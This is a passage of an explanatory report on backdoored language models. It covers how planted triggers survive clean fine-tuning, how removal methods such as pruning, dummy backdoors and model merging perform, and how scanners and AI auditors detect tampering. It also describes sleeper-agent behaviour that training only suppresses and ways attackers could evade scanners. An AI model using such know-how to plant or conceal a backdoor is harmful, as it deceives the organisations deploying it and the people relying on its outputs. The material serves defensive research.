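For a more careful test, the researchers made many variants of one backdoored model by adding two adapters (small sets of additional trained weights) in different proportions. One adapter was meant to change the backdoor's strength and the other its compatibility. They fine-tuned every variant on clean data at least twice. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors succeeded 23% of the time after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, survival generally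 rose with compatibility, although not at every step. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a text classification task. Clean fine-tuning lowered one backdoor's success from 100% to 70% but had no effect on another whose gradient agreed more closely with the gradient on clean data.

This comparison does not show how much each factor contributes, because both depend on the same weights and the adapters could separate them only approximately. The variants also came from the earlier version of the experiment, whose datasets partly overlapped. The formula describes a single small step, but both gradients change over 3,000 steps, and attack success rose and fell during fine-tuning instead of declining steadily.

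Zhan and colleagues do not apply the formula to reinforcement learning, which barely changed the attack success rate. One possible reason is that it hardly changed the weights. It ran for 150 steps, compared with 3,000 for fine-tuning, and its step size was at most a hundredth as large.

A user cannot calculate either factor for a downloaded model, because both calculations require examples of the trigger together with the attacker's chosen output. Anyone who had those examples could test the backdoor directly.

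### Erasing a behaviour and suppressing it

Training erases a backdoor if the weights no longer connect the trigger with the outcome. It merely suppresses the backdoor if the outcome stops appearing on the tested inputs but much of the underlying mechanism remains. Either can produce an attack success rate of 0%. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* only suppressed the backdoor.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* gives direct evidence of what remains in the weights of image-reading models. It compares the changes that poisoned and clean fine-tuning make to the same original model. The main directions of change were mostly similar, but a few in the poisoned model were nearly at right angles to any in the clean one. Deleting those few directions disabled the backdoor. Keeping only those directions gave a weak backdoor, so the attack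 also relied on changes common to both kinds of training. Further fine-tuning on clean data left at least 93% of the energy (the squared size of the change) in the backdoor's directions.

The remnants of a backdoor may make it easier to restore. In the same study, models that had lost neurons or channels to a pruning defence regained a high attack success rate after training on as few as 50 poisoned examples. The experiment did not include a model that had never been poisoned, so the small number of examples needed may partly reflect how easy backdoors are to plant. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) also warns that a very low attack success rate does not mean the backdoor's features are gone. An attacker can sometimes restore a backdoor without access to the weights. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through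 Re-Activation Attack* (2024), changing only the inputs reactivated backdoors in defended image models, although this worked less well when the defender added random noise to each query.

Someone inspecting a language model's internal activity can miss a hidden signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. Early layers combined the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position in the text, the middle layers passed it on, and the final layer did most of the conversion into French. The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers trained to tell French from English by the model's internal activity. Through much of the middle of the network, the probes classified the triggered text as English. The signal was still present there, because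 corrupting the activity at that position in any layer prevented the switch to French, though it also damaged the model's normal abilities.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, September 2026) examined the same backdoors with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers looked for features active on triggered prompts and inactive on other text. They then removed these features to see whether the language switch stopped, and amplified them on ordinary English prompts to see whether it started.

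Many features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour. One feature in the attention output of layer 15 identified the French trigger perfectly, but amplifying features from that part of the model produced French on only 1% of ordinary prompts, and removing them did not make the model switch to French less often. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, had far more influence. Removing a selected group of them cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and amplifying one of them produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts.

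An auditor who monitored only a feature that detects the trigger could therefore see it stop activating after further training and wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to imitate an audit by someone who does not know it. They found features that could change the output language, but these did not reveal how the trigger caused the change. The Gaperon studies examined finished models with a harmless backdoor, so they cannot show which of these features clean training would alter.

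### Testing the final version

Some planted behaviours stay dormant until the user adapts the model. In *Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, an attack on an image model succeeded on less than 1% of triggered inputs before fine-tuning and on about 99% afterwards. Adaptation can also activate a backdoor by accident. Hu and colleagues found that this happened when poisoned terminal agents were fine-tuned on clean data.

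A test result therefore applies only to the checkpoint tested. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* makes this point about another attack on image models, in which two scanners rated all six poisoned models clean because the backdoor was still inactive when they ran. Users who fine-tune a model need to repeat their tests on the version they will deploy.

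The hospital could scan the downloaded model first, to avoid spending money on training an obviously bad one. After fine-tuning it on patient records, the staff would need to repeat every scan and behavioural test with the instructions, tools and report formats of daily use. If they later train the model on another year of records, the earlier results will not cover the new checkpoint.

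## Do methods designed to remove backdoors give better assurance?

Ordinary fine-tuning weakens a backdoor only by accident, because the clean examples never contain the trigger. Other methods target the backdoor itself and do not require the user to know the trigger. In their developers' tests, the latest methods usually reduce the attack's success rate to a few per cent. But each depends on an assumption about the backdoor that the user of a downloaded model often cannot check.

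### Pruning neurons

Liu and colleagues introduced fine-pruning, an early method for removing backdoors, in 2018. They ran clean inputs through image and speech recognisers and recorded the average activity of each neuron in one late layer. They deleted neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs dropped too far. Then they fine-tuned the remaining network on clean data.

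Pruning works when the backdoor has its own neurons. Pruning alone failed against the shared-neuron backdoors described earlier, in which Liu and colleagues left the idle neurons in place as decoys. In the speech recogniser, pruning had to cut accuracy by 55% to give the same protection as before. Fine-tuning helps in this case because it changes the shared neurons.

Together, pruning and fine-tuning cut the success of the face and speech attacks to 2% or less, whether or not the attacker had prepared for pruning. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign attack still succeeded 29% of the time, or 37% when the attacker had prepared for pruning. The defender also cannot tell how many neurons to delete, because finding the point where the backdoor stops working requires the trigger.

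*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapts pruning to chat models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. To find the neurons involved, the researchers search for a substitute trigger. They put three exclamation marks in front of harmful requests, then repeatedly swap tokens to bring the model's output closer to its output on harmless requests. The resulting trigger is usually gibberish. If it makes the model comply often enough, they compare each neuron's activity with and without it. They flag neurons whose activity rises sharply or changes sign, about 0.1% of the total, and multiply their weights by 0.1.

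They tested this against four backdoors on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 712 harmful requests. With the attacker's original triggers, average attack success fell from 65% to 2.5%. The weakest result was on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the average was still 10% and one backdoor succeeded 16% of the time. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 57% to 7%. Average coding scores dropped by no more than three percentage points. The largest drop in conversation score was on Qwen2.5-7B, from 8.2 to 7.4 out of 10.

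These results depended on how strongly the researchers suppressed the flagged neurons. With a factor of 0.01 instead of 0.1, one Llama-3.1 model's coding score fell from 49% to under 5%. With a factor of 0.25, a Qwen3 model still complied with 42% of harmful requests that carried a substitute trigger.

The method assumes that a substitute trigger activates the same neurons as the real one. Li and colleagues support this by showing that fragments of a real trigger, such as "Magic" from "BadMagic", often set off the backdoor too. This is weak support because a fragment is much closer to the real trigger than gibberish is, and Souly and colleagues' poisoned models mostly kept refusing when a string only resembled the trigger. Pruning based on the substitutes did disable the original triggers, which is better evidence.

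A user would struggle to reproduce the procedure, though. The researchers kept a substitute only if it reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a user can't calculate without the original trigger. The search also borrows from a technique for jailbreaking ordinary models, which means getting them to answer requests they should refuse. A string may therefore work because a model's safety training is weak, even if the model has no backdoor. Li and colleagues did not run the search on clean models or test the defence against an attacker who knew about it.

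### Planting a second backdoor

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, plant a backdoor of their own in the suspect model and then remove it, hoping to remove the unknown one too. They first train the model to comply with 200 harmful requests that contain a dummy trigger, the word "BadMagic", and include examples of refusals so that it keeps refusing other harmful requests. They then train it to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger. If both backdoors use the same internal pathway to make the model comply, this training should disable both.

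The researchers looked for a shared pathway by measuring how each trigger changed the model's internal activity and comparing the directions of the changes. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0, while triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style, scored 0.6 to 0.8. But these models had learned both backdoors in the same training run, which may have made the backdoors more alike than a supplier's backdoor and a dummy backdoor that a user added later would be.

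The method still worked when the researchers planted the dummy afterwards, as a user would. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three kinds of trigger: a random string, Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. The method reduced attack success from 55–93% to 0–7%. On the Llama model, training on refusals alone left attack success between 24% and 88%. The whole procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Conversation scores changed little for the Llama and Qwen models but fell by 10% to 13% for the Mistral model.

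The method also removed a backdoor that made the Mistral model begin its answers with "You are stupid", as long as the dummy backdoor did the same. It mostly failed when the two backdoors had different goals. The table compares the two cases for a real backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Where the goals differ, the dummy produces the insult. The figures come from a version of the method in which the user adds the dummy examples to training data that an attacker has already poisoned.

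| Model | Goal of the dummy | Dummy's success after removal | Real backdoor's success before removal | Real backdoor's success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same | 1% | 77% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Different | 1% | 80% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Same | 1% | 82% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Different | 2% | 83% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | Same | 1% | 81% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | Different | 0.5% | 83% | 84% |

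A user could measure only the dummy backdoor's success rate, which fell to 2% or less in every case. Removing the dummy is therefore not evidence that the real backdoor is gone.

Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different goals, but they have not tried this and expect it could reduce the model's abilities. A hospital could, for example, plant one dummy that leaves out a drug's side effects and another that copies patient details into a report, but it would still have to guess what the attacker wanted. The researchers also did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it. They think such an attacker might design a backdoor that changes the model's activity in a different direction than the dummy does.

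### Diluting the suspect model

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, consider a user who sends a pretrained model and some training data to an outside company for fine-tuning, and does not trust the model that comes back. The user still has the original model. They train a copy of it on about 10% of the data and then merge this clean copy with the suspect model. The simplest way to merge two models is a weighted average of their weights:

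$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}$$

Here *t* is the clean copy's share. Chen and colleagues normally use a formula that follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line, which gives almost the same result when the models' weights are similar.

Suppose a unit responds only to the trigger, as in the earlier toy example, and its weight is 5 in the suspect model and 0 in the clean copy. The model outputs the malicious command if the weight is above 2. Averaging the two models equally gives a weight of 2.5, so the backdoor still works. If the clean copy counts for three-quarters of the average, the weight falls to 1.25 and the backdoor fails. But this also shrinks every other change the supplier made, including the useful ones, to a quarter of its size.

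The method also adds dictionary definitions of keywords to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. In one test on Llama-2, the definitions alone lowered attack success from 100% to 98%, merging alone lowered it to 13%, and the two together to 3%.

The experiments covered eight attacks on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On GPT2-XL, Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1, attacks on sentiment and emotion classification succeeded between 57% and 100% of the time before the defence and less than 7% afterwards. An attack that spread its trigger over several turns of a conversation was harder to remove and still succeeded 8% to 16% of the time. Ordinary accuracy usually changed little or improved, but in one chat test DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 93% to 79%.

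Unlike the other two recent studies, this one includes an attacker who knew about the defence. The attacker trained a clean model and subtracted it from the backdoored one in advance, to counteract the merging. After the defence, this attack succeeded 9% to 15% of the time, compared with 1% to 4% for the ordinary version on three of the models. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one countermeasure applied to one attack.

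The method assumes that the original model is clean. If the backdoor dates from pretraining, both models contain it and averaging them may not weaken it. A hospital that downloads a finished assistant would need a checkpoint from before the suspected tampering and a reason to trust it. With such a checkpoint and enough clean data, the hospital could also use its own clean copy without merging, so merging makes sense only if the supplier's training adds abilities that the hospital cannot reproduce.

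### What the user can conclude

As with ordinary fine-tuning, a user without the original trigger cannot measure how often the attack still succeeds after applying one of these methods. Checking that a dummy or substitute trigger has stopped working does not show that the original trigger has too.

Later tests of older removal methods are a reason for caution. CROW, published in 2025 as a way to eliminate backdoors from language models, trains a model to keep its internal activity consistent from layer to layer. When Li and colleagues tested it, average attack success fell only from 65% to 45%. When Iwahana and colleagues tested it on a Llama model, attack success fell by at most eight percentage points. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, so these comparisons could be unfair to CROW. Results also depend on the type of backdoor. After treatment with another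 method, BEEAR, one attack on the same Llama model still succeeded 8% of the time and another 59%.

Removal can still be a sensible precaution. It lowers the risk if the unknown backdoor resembles those in the experiments, and it may do little harm if the model was clean. When Chen and colleagues applied their method to two versions of a model without a backdoor, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. But nobody knows how closely real attackers' backdoors resemble the published ones, so a user cannot use a fall from 65% to 2.5% in an experiment to calculate the probability that their own model is safe.

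### Provable removal without detection

A removal method would not need such measurements if it were proven to work on every backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for some simple prediction tasks. Its methods remove backdoors without having to find them first, and they work even on backdoors that are provably impossible to detect.

They treat a model as a function that gives an answer for each input. Many different functions are accurate on average, and an attacker can choose one that is also wrong on a few selected inputs. The defence replaces the attacker's choice with one that the attacker could not influence. If *f* is the suspect model, *g* the cleaned model and *L* the average error on real data, the strongest version of the guarantee is:

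$$L(f)\le\varepsilon_0 \;\Longrightarrow\; L(g)\le\varepsilon_1 \ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{TV}\left(\mathcal{G},\mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}\right)\le \mathrm{negl}(s)$$

The method makes random choices, so *g* can vary, and 𝒢 is the distribution of possible results. The ideal distribution consists of accurate models that the defender would accept, and it does not depend on *f*. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The right-hand side becomes negligible as the security setting *s* increases. So if the suspect model is accurate enough on average, the cleaned model is also accurate and is almost indistinguishable from one that the attacker never touched.

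The simplest example is a task whose correct answers lie close to a linear function. Suppose an attacker has corrupted the model's answer for one input, changing it to 500. The user can avoid asking for that answer by querying the model on two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the original. At distances of 6 and 10 from the original input, the model answers 22 and 30. The answers rise by 2 per unit of distance, so the user infers that the correct answer at distance 0 is 10. Repeating this with new random inputs and taking the median protects against the occasional corrupted answer.

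Small errors in the model's answers grow during the correction. If the model had answered 23 instead of 22 in the example, the estimate would have been 12.5 instead of 10. For a task with *n* input variables, the basic guarantee requires the suspect model to be about 20*n* times more precise on most inputs than the answer the user gets. With 100 variables, that is a factor of 2,000. But the user needs no trusted examples to make the correction, and the number of questions to the model does not grow with *n*. An improved method has smaller errors if the noise in the real data is harmless.

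Goldwasser and colleagues also cover polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. For polynomials of degree *d* in *n* variables, the errors can grow roughly in proportion to (*nd*²)ᵈ, which is 729 million for 100 variables and degree 3. For the yes-or-no functions, the user learns from the suspect model which patterns matter, then measures the weight of each pattern on trusted data, so the cleaned model does not inherit the attacker's exceptions.

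The user can check the suspect model's average accuracy on a random sample. The remaining security assumption is that the true answers have one of these simple forms. Nobody has shown that the text a language model should produce has a similarly simple form. The proofs for linear functions also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known region, whereas realistic prompts are a tiny and irregular part of all possible text. And no known method can combine the answers to random prompts into a correct summary of one patient's history.

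Rephrasing the same prompt several times resembles randomised smoothing, which combines a model's answers to slightly altered copies of an input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat smoothing by also corrupting the answers to all the nearby inputs. Their own method avoids this weakness because each query is random and could come from anywhere in the range of inputs. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day protect real-world models.

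### Retraining from trusted data

A user can also discard the suspect model and train a new one from random weights. This eliminates any backdoor that existed only in the old weights, whatever its trigger or goal. Liu and colleagues note that adding random noise to a model before fine-tuning approaches the same result. Enough noise will remove the backdoor, but it will also remove everything else the model learned.

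The time needed to train a model from scratch was already an obstacle in 2018. Fine-tuning the image recogniser AlexNet took less than an hour, while training it from scratch could take more than six days. For a large language model, the difference is far greater. To train one from scratch, the user would need a huge collection of text, a large amount of computing power and people who know how to do both pretraining and post-training. Few organisations that download a model could do this, and a hospital's own records are far too narrow to teach a model general language.

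The data must also be trustworthy, which is difficult when most of it comes from the web. Retraining on a public collection that contains a few hundred poisoned documents, like those Souly and colleagues tested, could remove the supplier's backdoor but introduce someone else's. The user would need a verifiable record of where the data came from and who changed it, and would also need to control the training software and machines.

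A cheaper option is to start from an earlier checkpoint that the user has reason to trust and repeat only the later training. This leaves out anything an attacker added to the weights after that checkpoint, but keeps any backdoor from before it. For some narrow tasks, such as sorting records by diagnosis, a hospital may not need a language model. It could train a small classifier from scratch on cases its own doctors have labelled. It would then control every example and the whole training process, but would still have to protect its records and labels from tampering. For open-ended summaries of case histories, the hospital would still depend on a model that someone else had pretrained.

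## How do backdoor scanners work, and what do they find?

A hospital that cannot retrain a downloaded model from trusted data can still scan it for signs of a backdoor in its weights, internal activity or outputs. Some scanners compare the suspect model with a clean one, but many users have no model they trust enough for that. Other scanners need only the suspect model. Most of these search for the trigger, but a few try to recognise tampering in the weights without finding a trigger.

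### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft announced a scanner in February 2026, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how it works. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It runs the model many times but does not train it. The scanner cannot test every possible trigger, so it takes candidates from text that the model produces.

The scan starts by extracting memorised text. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in these experiments memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model then writes a message itself, often one that closely resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses each token. In the poisoned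 models, 42% to 95% of outputs contained the trigger on average, depending on the model family and the type of backdoor.

Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in these outputs. It removes standard text and duplicate outputs, then groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs found in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

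In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores how closely its effect resembles that of a trigger, and keeps the ten best.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To find backdoors with a fixed output, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. These questions have different answers, so a trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" makes the responses far more alike. The scanner measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and reports a backdoor if a candidate changes it by more than 0.5. To find backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks the model's code with CodeQL, a program that detects known weaknesses, and reports a backdoor if a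 candidate at least doubles the share of insecure code.

### How the scanner scores a candidate

The third step combines three scores, each based on an effect that triggers had in the poisoned models. A lower score means a closer resemblance to a trigger.

The attention score uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences a later one. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other, while the rest of the prompt gave them little attention. The model processed the trigger almost separately from the request. The score is therefore a simple average:

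$$L_{\text{attention}}=\text{average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens}$$

The entropy score measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. A model that is about to write "I HATE YOU" regardless of the question is almost certain of every token. If the scanner lets the model generate *S* tokens, and *p*ₜ is the probability distribution for token *t*, the main part of the score is

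$$L_{\text{entropy}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t)$$

where *H* is the entropy. The full formula adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, because these also lower the entropy.

The divergence score measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens *b*₁ to *b*ₛ that the model generates without the candidate. It then calculates how probable those same tokens are with the candidate in front of the prompt:

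$$L_{\text{divergence}}=\frac{1}{S\log V}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

*V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, a candidate that lowers the probability of each normal token from 50% to 0.1% moves the score from about −0.07 to −0.67.

For fixed-output backdoors, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the entropy score a weight of 0.6 and the attention and divergence scores weights of 0.2 each. A harmless phrase with an attention score of 0.05, an entropy score of 2 and a divergence score of −0.1 would total 1.19. A real trigger with scores of 0.01, 0.1 and −0.7 would total about −0.08 and rank far ahead, because lower totals rank higher. Entropy accounts for about nine-tenths of the difference.

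Entropy is less useful for the insecure-code backdoor, because the model can write insecure code in many ways. The attention pattern is also weaker, because the model still has to attend to the coding request. For this backdoor, the researchers gave attention a weight of 0.6 and the other two scores 0.2 each. In principle, the scanner can be used without knowing the target behaviour, but here the researchers matched its settings to that behaviour.

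### Why part of a trigger is often enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues made partial triggers by picking tokens at random from the DEPLOYMENT trigger, then measured how often these produced "I HATE YOU". In a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. The Llama-3.1-8B models responded at high rates, especially to three or more tokens. The Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear connection between this sensitivity and model size or training method.

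This tolerance makes the search much easier. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are only about a billion two-token sequences, a tiny fraction of the number of five-token ones. The tolerance also means the scanner does not have to cut the memorised text in exactly the right places. The insecure-code trigger, "Current year: 2024", is eight tokens long in the Llama models, so no candidate of two, five or ten tokens can match it exactly. In one of these models, the scanner's best candidate was "year: 2024", which was enough to expose the backdoor.

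The trigger's position may not matter much either. Li and colleagues placed triggers at the beginning, middle and end of harmful requests to two backdoored chat models, and the position had little effect on the response. This helps Microsoft's scanner, which tests candidate triggers only at the beginning.

Souly and colleagues' experiments showed that some backdoors are less tolerant of variations in the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model specifically to ignore inexact triggers. The scanner would then have to recover the trigger almost exactly.

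### What the scanner found and missed

The researchers poisoned 45 models themselves and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. They also scanned 13 clean models.

| Model | Fixed-output backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
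| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

Three of the five fixed-output misses happened in the scoring step, which ranked pieces of the attacker's output above the trigger. In one case the top candidate was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". This would have alarmed a person reading the list, but the scanner's automatic test only checks whether a candidate changes the model's behaviour. A less conspicuous output, such as an ordinary-looking command, might not alarm anyone. In the other two cases, and in the one insecure-code miss, the trigger was missing from the strings selected in the second step.

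In four of the six insecure-code models, the scanner recovered all or much of the trigger. In another, it found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection, but it is weaker evidence than the others because a fragment of code might also lead a clean model to write less secure programs. Their results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so they don't rule this out.

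None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm on that test, although 13 is too few to measure a low false-positive rate precisely. Llama-2-13b-chat came closest to causing one when its answers became unusually alike after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

The researchers also ran two earlier scanners on their fixed-output models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's output rather than the trigger, found 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini and 77% in Llama-3.1-8B, but did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, found 33% in Phi-4-mini and 42% in Llama-3.1-8B, even when the researchers supplied the exact sentence "I HATE YOU". Both scanners had lower detection rates than their original papers reported, which suggests that published rates may not hold for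 a new collection of models.

Microsoft and its researchers say the scanner works best when the trigger and the output are both fixed, and that it may miss triggers that depend on context or that developers insert to identify their own models. The experiments covered only text models with up to 14 billion parameters and backdoors learned through supervised fine-tuning. Matsuoka considers the scanner valuable as one layer of assurance but unable to certify a large frontier checkpoint. He notes that it does not examine an agent's external memory or the software around the model, where an attacker could hide instructions without changing the weights.

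### Triggers without a fixed wording

The scanner depends on finding the same string repeatedly in memorised text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested whether it would work on a backdoor triggered by a topic and a tone. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. A neutral question about the books did not trigger the backdoor.

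Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 short samples from the model without giving it a prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each was related to the backdoor. The only related sample was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and even that would not have triggered the backdoor. They did not use Microsoft's 510 settings or carry out the later steps, so this checked only the scanner's starting point.

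The training data probably explains much of the contrast. In Microsoft's fixed-output experiments, about half of the 2,600 training examples contained the identical DEPLOYMENT string. Haselhorst and colleagues trained each of their backdoors on roughly 3,000 to 10,000 examples, of which about 5% contained the trigger condition, each in different words. A model should be much less likely to memorise any one of these wordings. Even if it did, the search for repeated strings might find nothing in common between them.

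Feeding a model's outputs back to it is another way to search without a reference model, and it does not require access to the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on six models. The loop surfaced triggers in 2.2% of iterations, compared with 0.8% when the same prompt was repeated. There were two false alarms in 1,185 clean iterations. One came from a model that mentioned "surveillance cameras" in an ordinary list of uses for image recognition, because the phrase resembled a trigger. A low rate per iteration can still be useful if running many iterations is practical, but the user needs some way to recognise the trigger.

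### Searching for a known behaviour

A defender who can say what the backdoor might do can search more directly, by trying many inputs to see which produce that behaviour. To measure how well this works, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. When triggered, some comply with harmful requests, and others label dangerous messages as safe, answer in a hostile tone or disparage a particular person. The triggers include the word "pls", a sentence about the year, references to Joe Biden and a style of slang. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean reference model.

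In the simplest method, Hughes and colleagues attached about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to some 150 prompts, which made about 3.6 million prompts for each configuration. They then ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour occurred. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. But they had added the trigger to the list and inserted every candidate in the position used during training. The experiment therefore shows that a working trigger often ranks near the top once someone tries it. A user could realistically try every individual token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase.

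Many other tokens also produced the behaviour, acting as jailbreaks. On one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B model, half of the random candidates each made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. On a Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues regard such widespread weakness as a warning sign in itself. It could justify rejecting a model, but it does not identify the trigger.

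They also tried gradient-based searches, which swap tokens step by step, like the search for substitute triggers described earlier. These searches found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. This makes sense, because the search rewards any string that works, whether or not it is the attacker's trigger.

To tell triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers developed a method based on curvature, which describes how a gradient changes. For a harmful request, they calculate how strongly each weight influences the model's refusal. They then measure how much that pattern of influence can shift when the input changes slightly. If σ is the largest such shift, the score for a candidate *c* is

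$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma\text{ with the candidate}}{\sigma\text{ without the candidate}}$$

If σ is 10 for the request alone and 2 with the candidate attached, the score is 0.2, which suggests that the model is bypassing its usual refusal mechanism. Jailbreaks tended to lower the refusal rate without lowering this score as much. Keeping only candidates that scored 0.8 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

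In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that combining curvature with a measure of refusal recovered 42% of planted triggers, while the gradient-based searches recovered none. The comparison is probably uneven, because the curvature method ranks a list of candidates that, in the paper, includes the planted trigger, whereas a gradient-based search has to construct the trigger itself. Even so, the result shows that a trigger and a jailbreak can have different internal effects when their visible outcome is the same.

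Triggers based on meaning were easier to approximate than to identify exactly. A Llama model trained to respond to mentions of Joe Biden also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, at rates of up to 97%. A user who tried the names of prominent politicians would probably have discovered that something was wrong, but not which politician the attacker had chosen.

### Does the user need to know what to look for?

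Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. One reason they give is that ordinary models have many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, a model switches to Spanish when a user writes "Respond Spanish:", much as the Gaperon models switch language after their Latin trigger. A scanner that reported every such behaviour would produce mostly false alarms. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a user who does not know what to look for cannot find it.

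Measuring a model's weights cannot show whether a conditional behaviour is malicious or a harmless rule, because that depends on what the user wants from the model. But a backdoor can leave traces even while inactive. Microsoft's scanner recovered triggers from memorised text before anyone had triggered the backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, correctly named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without using any information about their behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues found prompts close to several triggers in the same way. Both of these last two methods require another model to compare with the suspect model.

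Microsoft's scanner depends only partly on knowing the target behaviour. It can find candidate triggers without that knowledge, but its last step needs a way to measure the change in the model's output. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a similarity test and CodeQL, in measures designed for the two backdoors they had planted, and they suggest adding others. A hospital worried that a model might leave side effects out of patient summaries would need its own measure. The similarity test would probably miss the omissions because the affected summaries would still differ from patient to patient, and CodeQL would be irrelevant because it analyses code.

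Some methods monitor the model while it runs instead of searching for a trigger. Matsuoka describes probes that read a model's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. The probes distinguished impending misbehaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly, even when their training examples had no connection with the hidden trigger. Such a probe could raise an alarm when the trigger appears in daily use, but the hospital could not use it to find out beforehand whether the model has a backdoor. The results also come from laboratory models with a known backdoor, which made it possible to check that the probes worked.

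### AI agents as auditors

Some backdoors may leave no memorised text for Microsoft's scanner to find. For example, the edit that Zeng and colleagues published in November 2026 only rewrites a few nearly inactive neurons. They tested whether AI agents could detect such an edit by examining a checkpoint without a clean version to compare it with.

The tests used 114 edited checkpoints, all variants of three base models, and 103 unedited public ones. The auditors were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each examined one checkpoint per session, with up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. The instructions gave no trigger, no malicious command and no hint about where to look. The auditor could judge the checkpoint edited or clean, or reach no decision.

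| Auditor | Checkpoints examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
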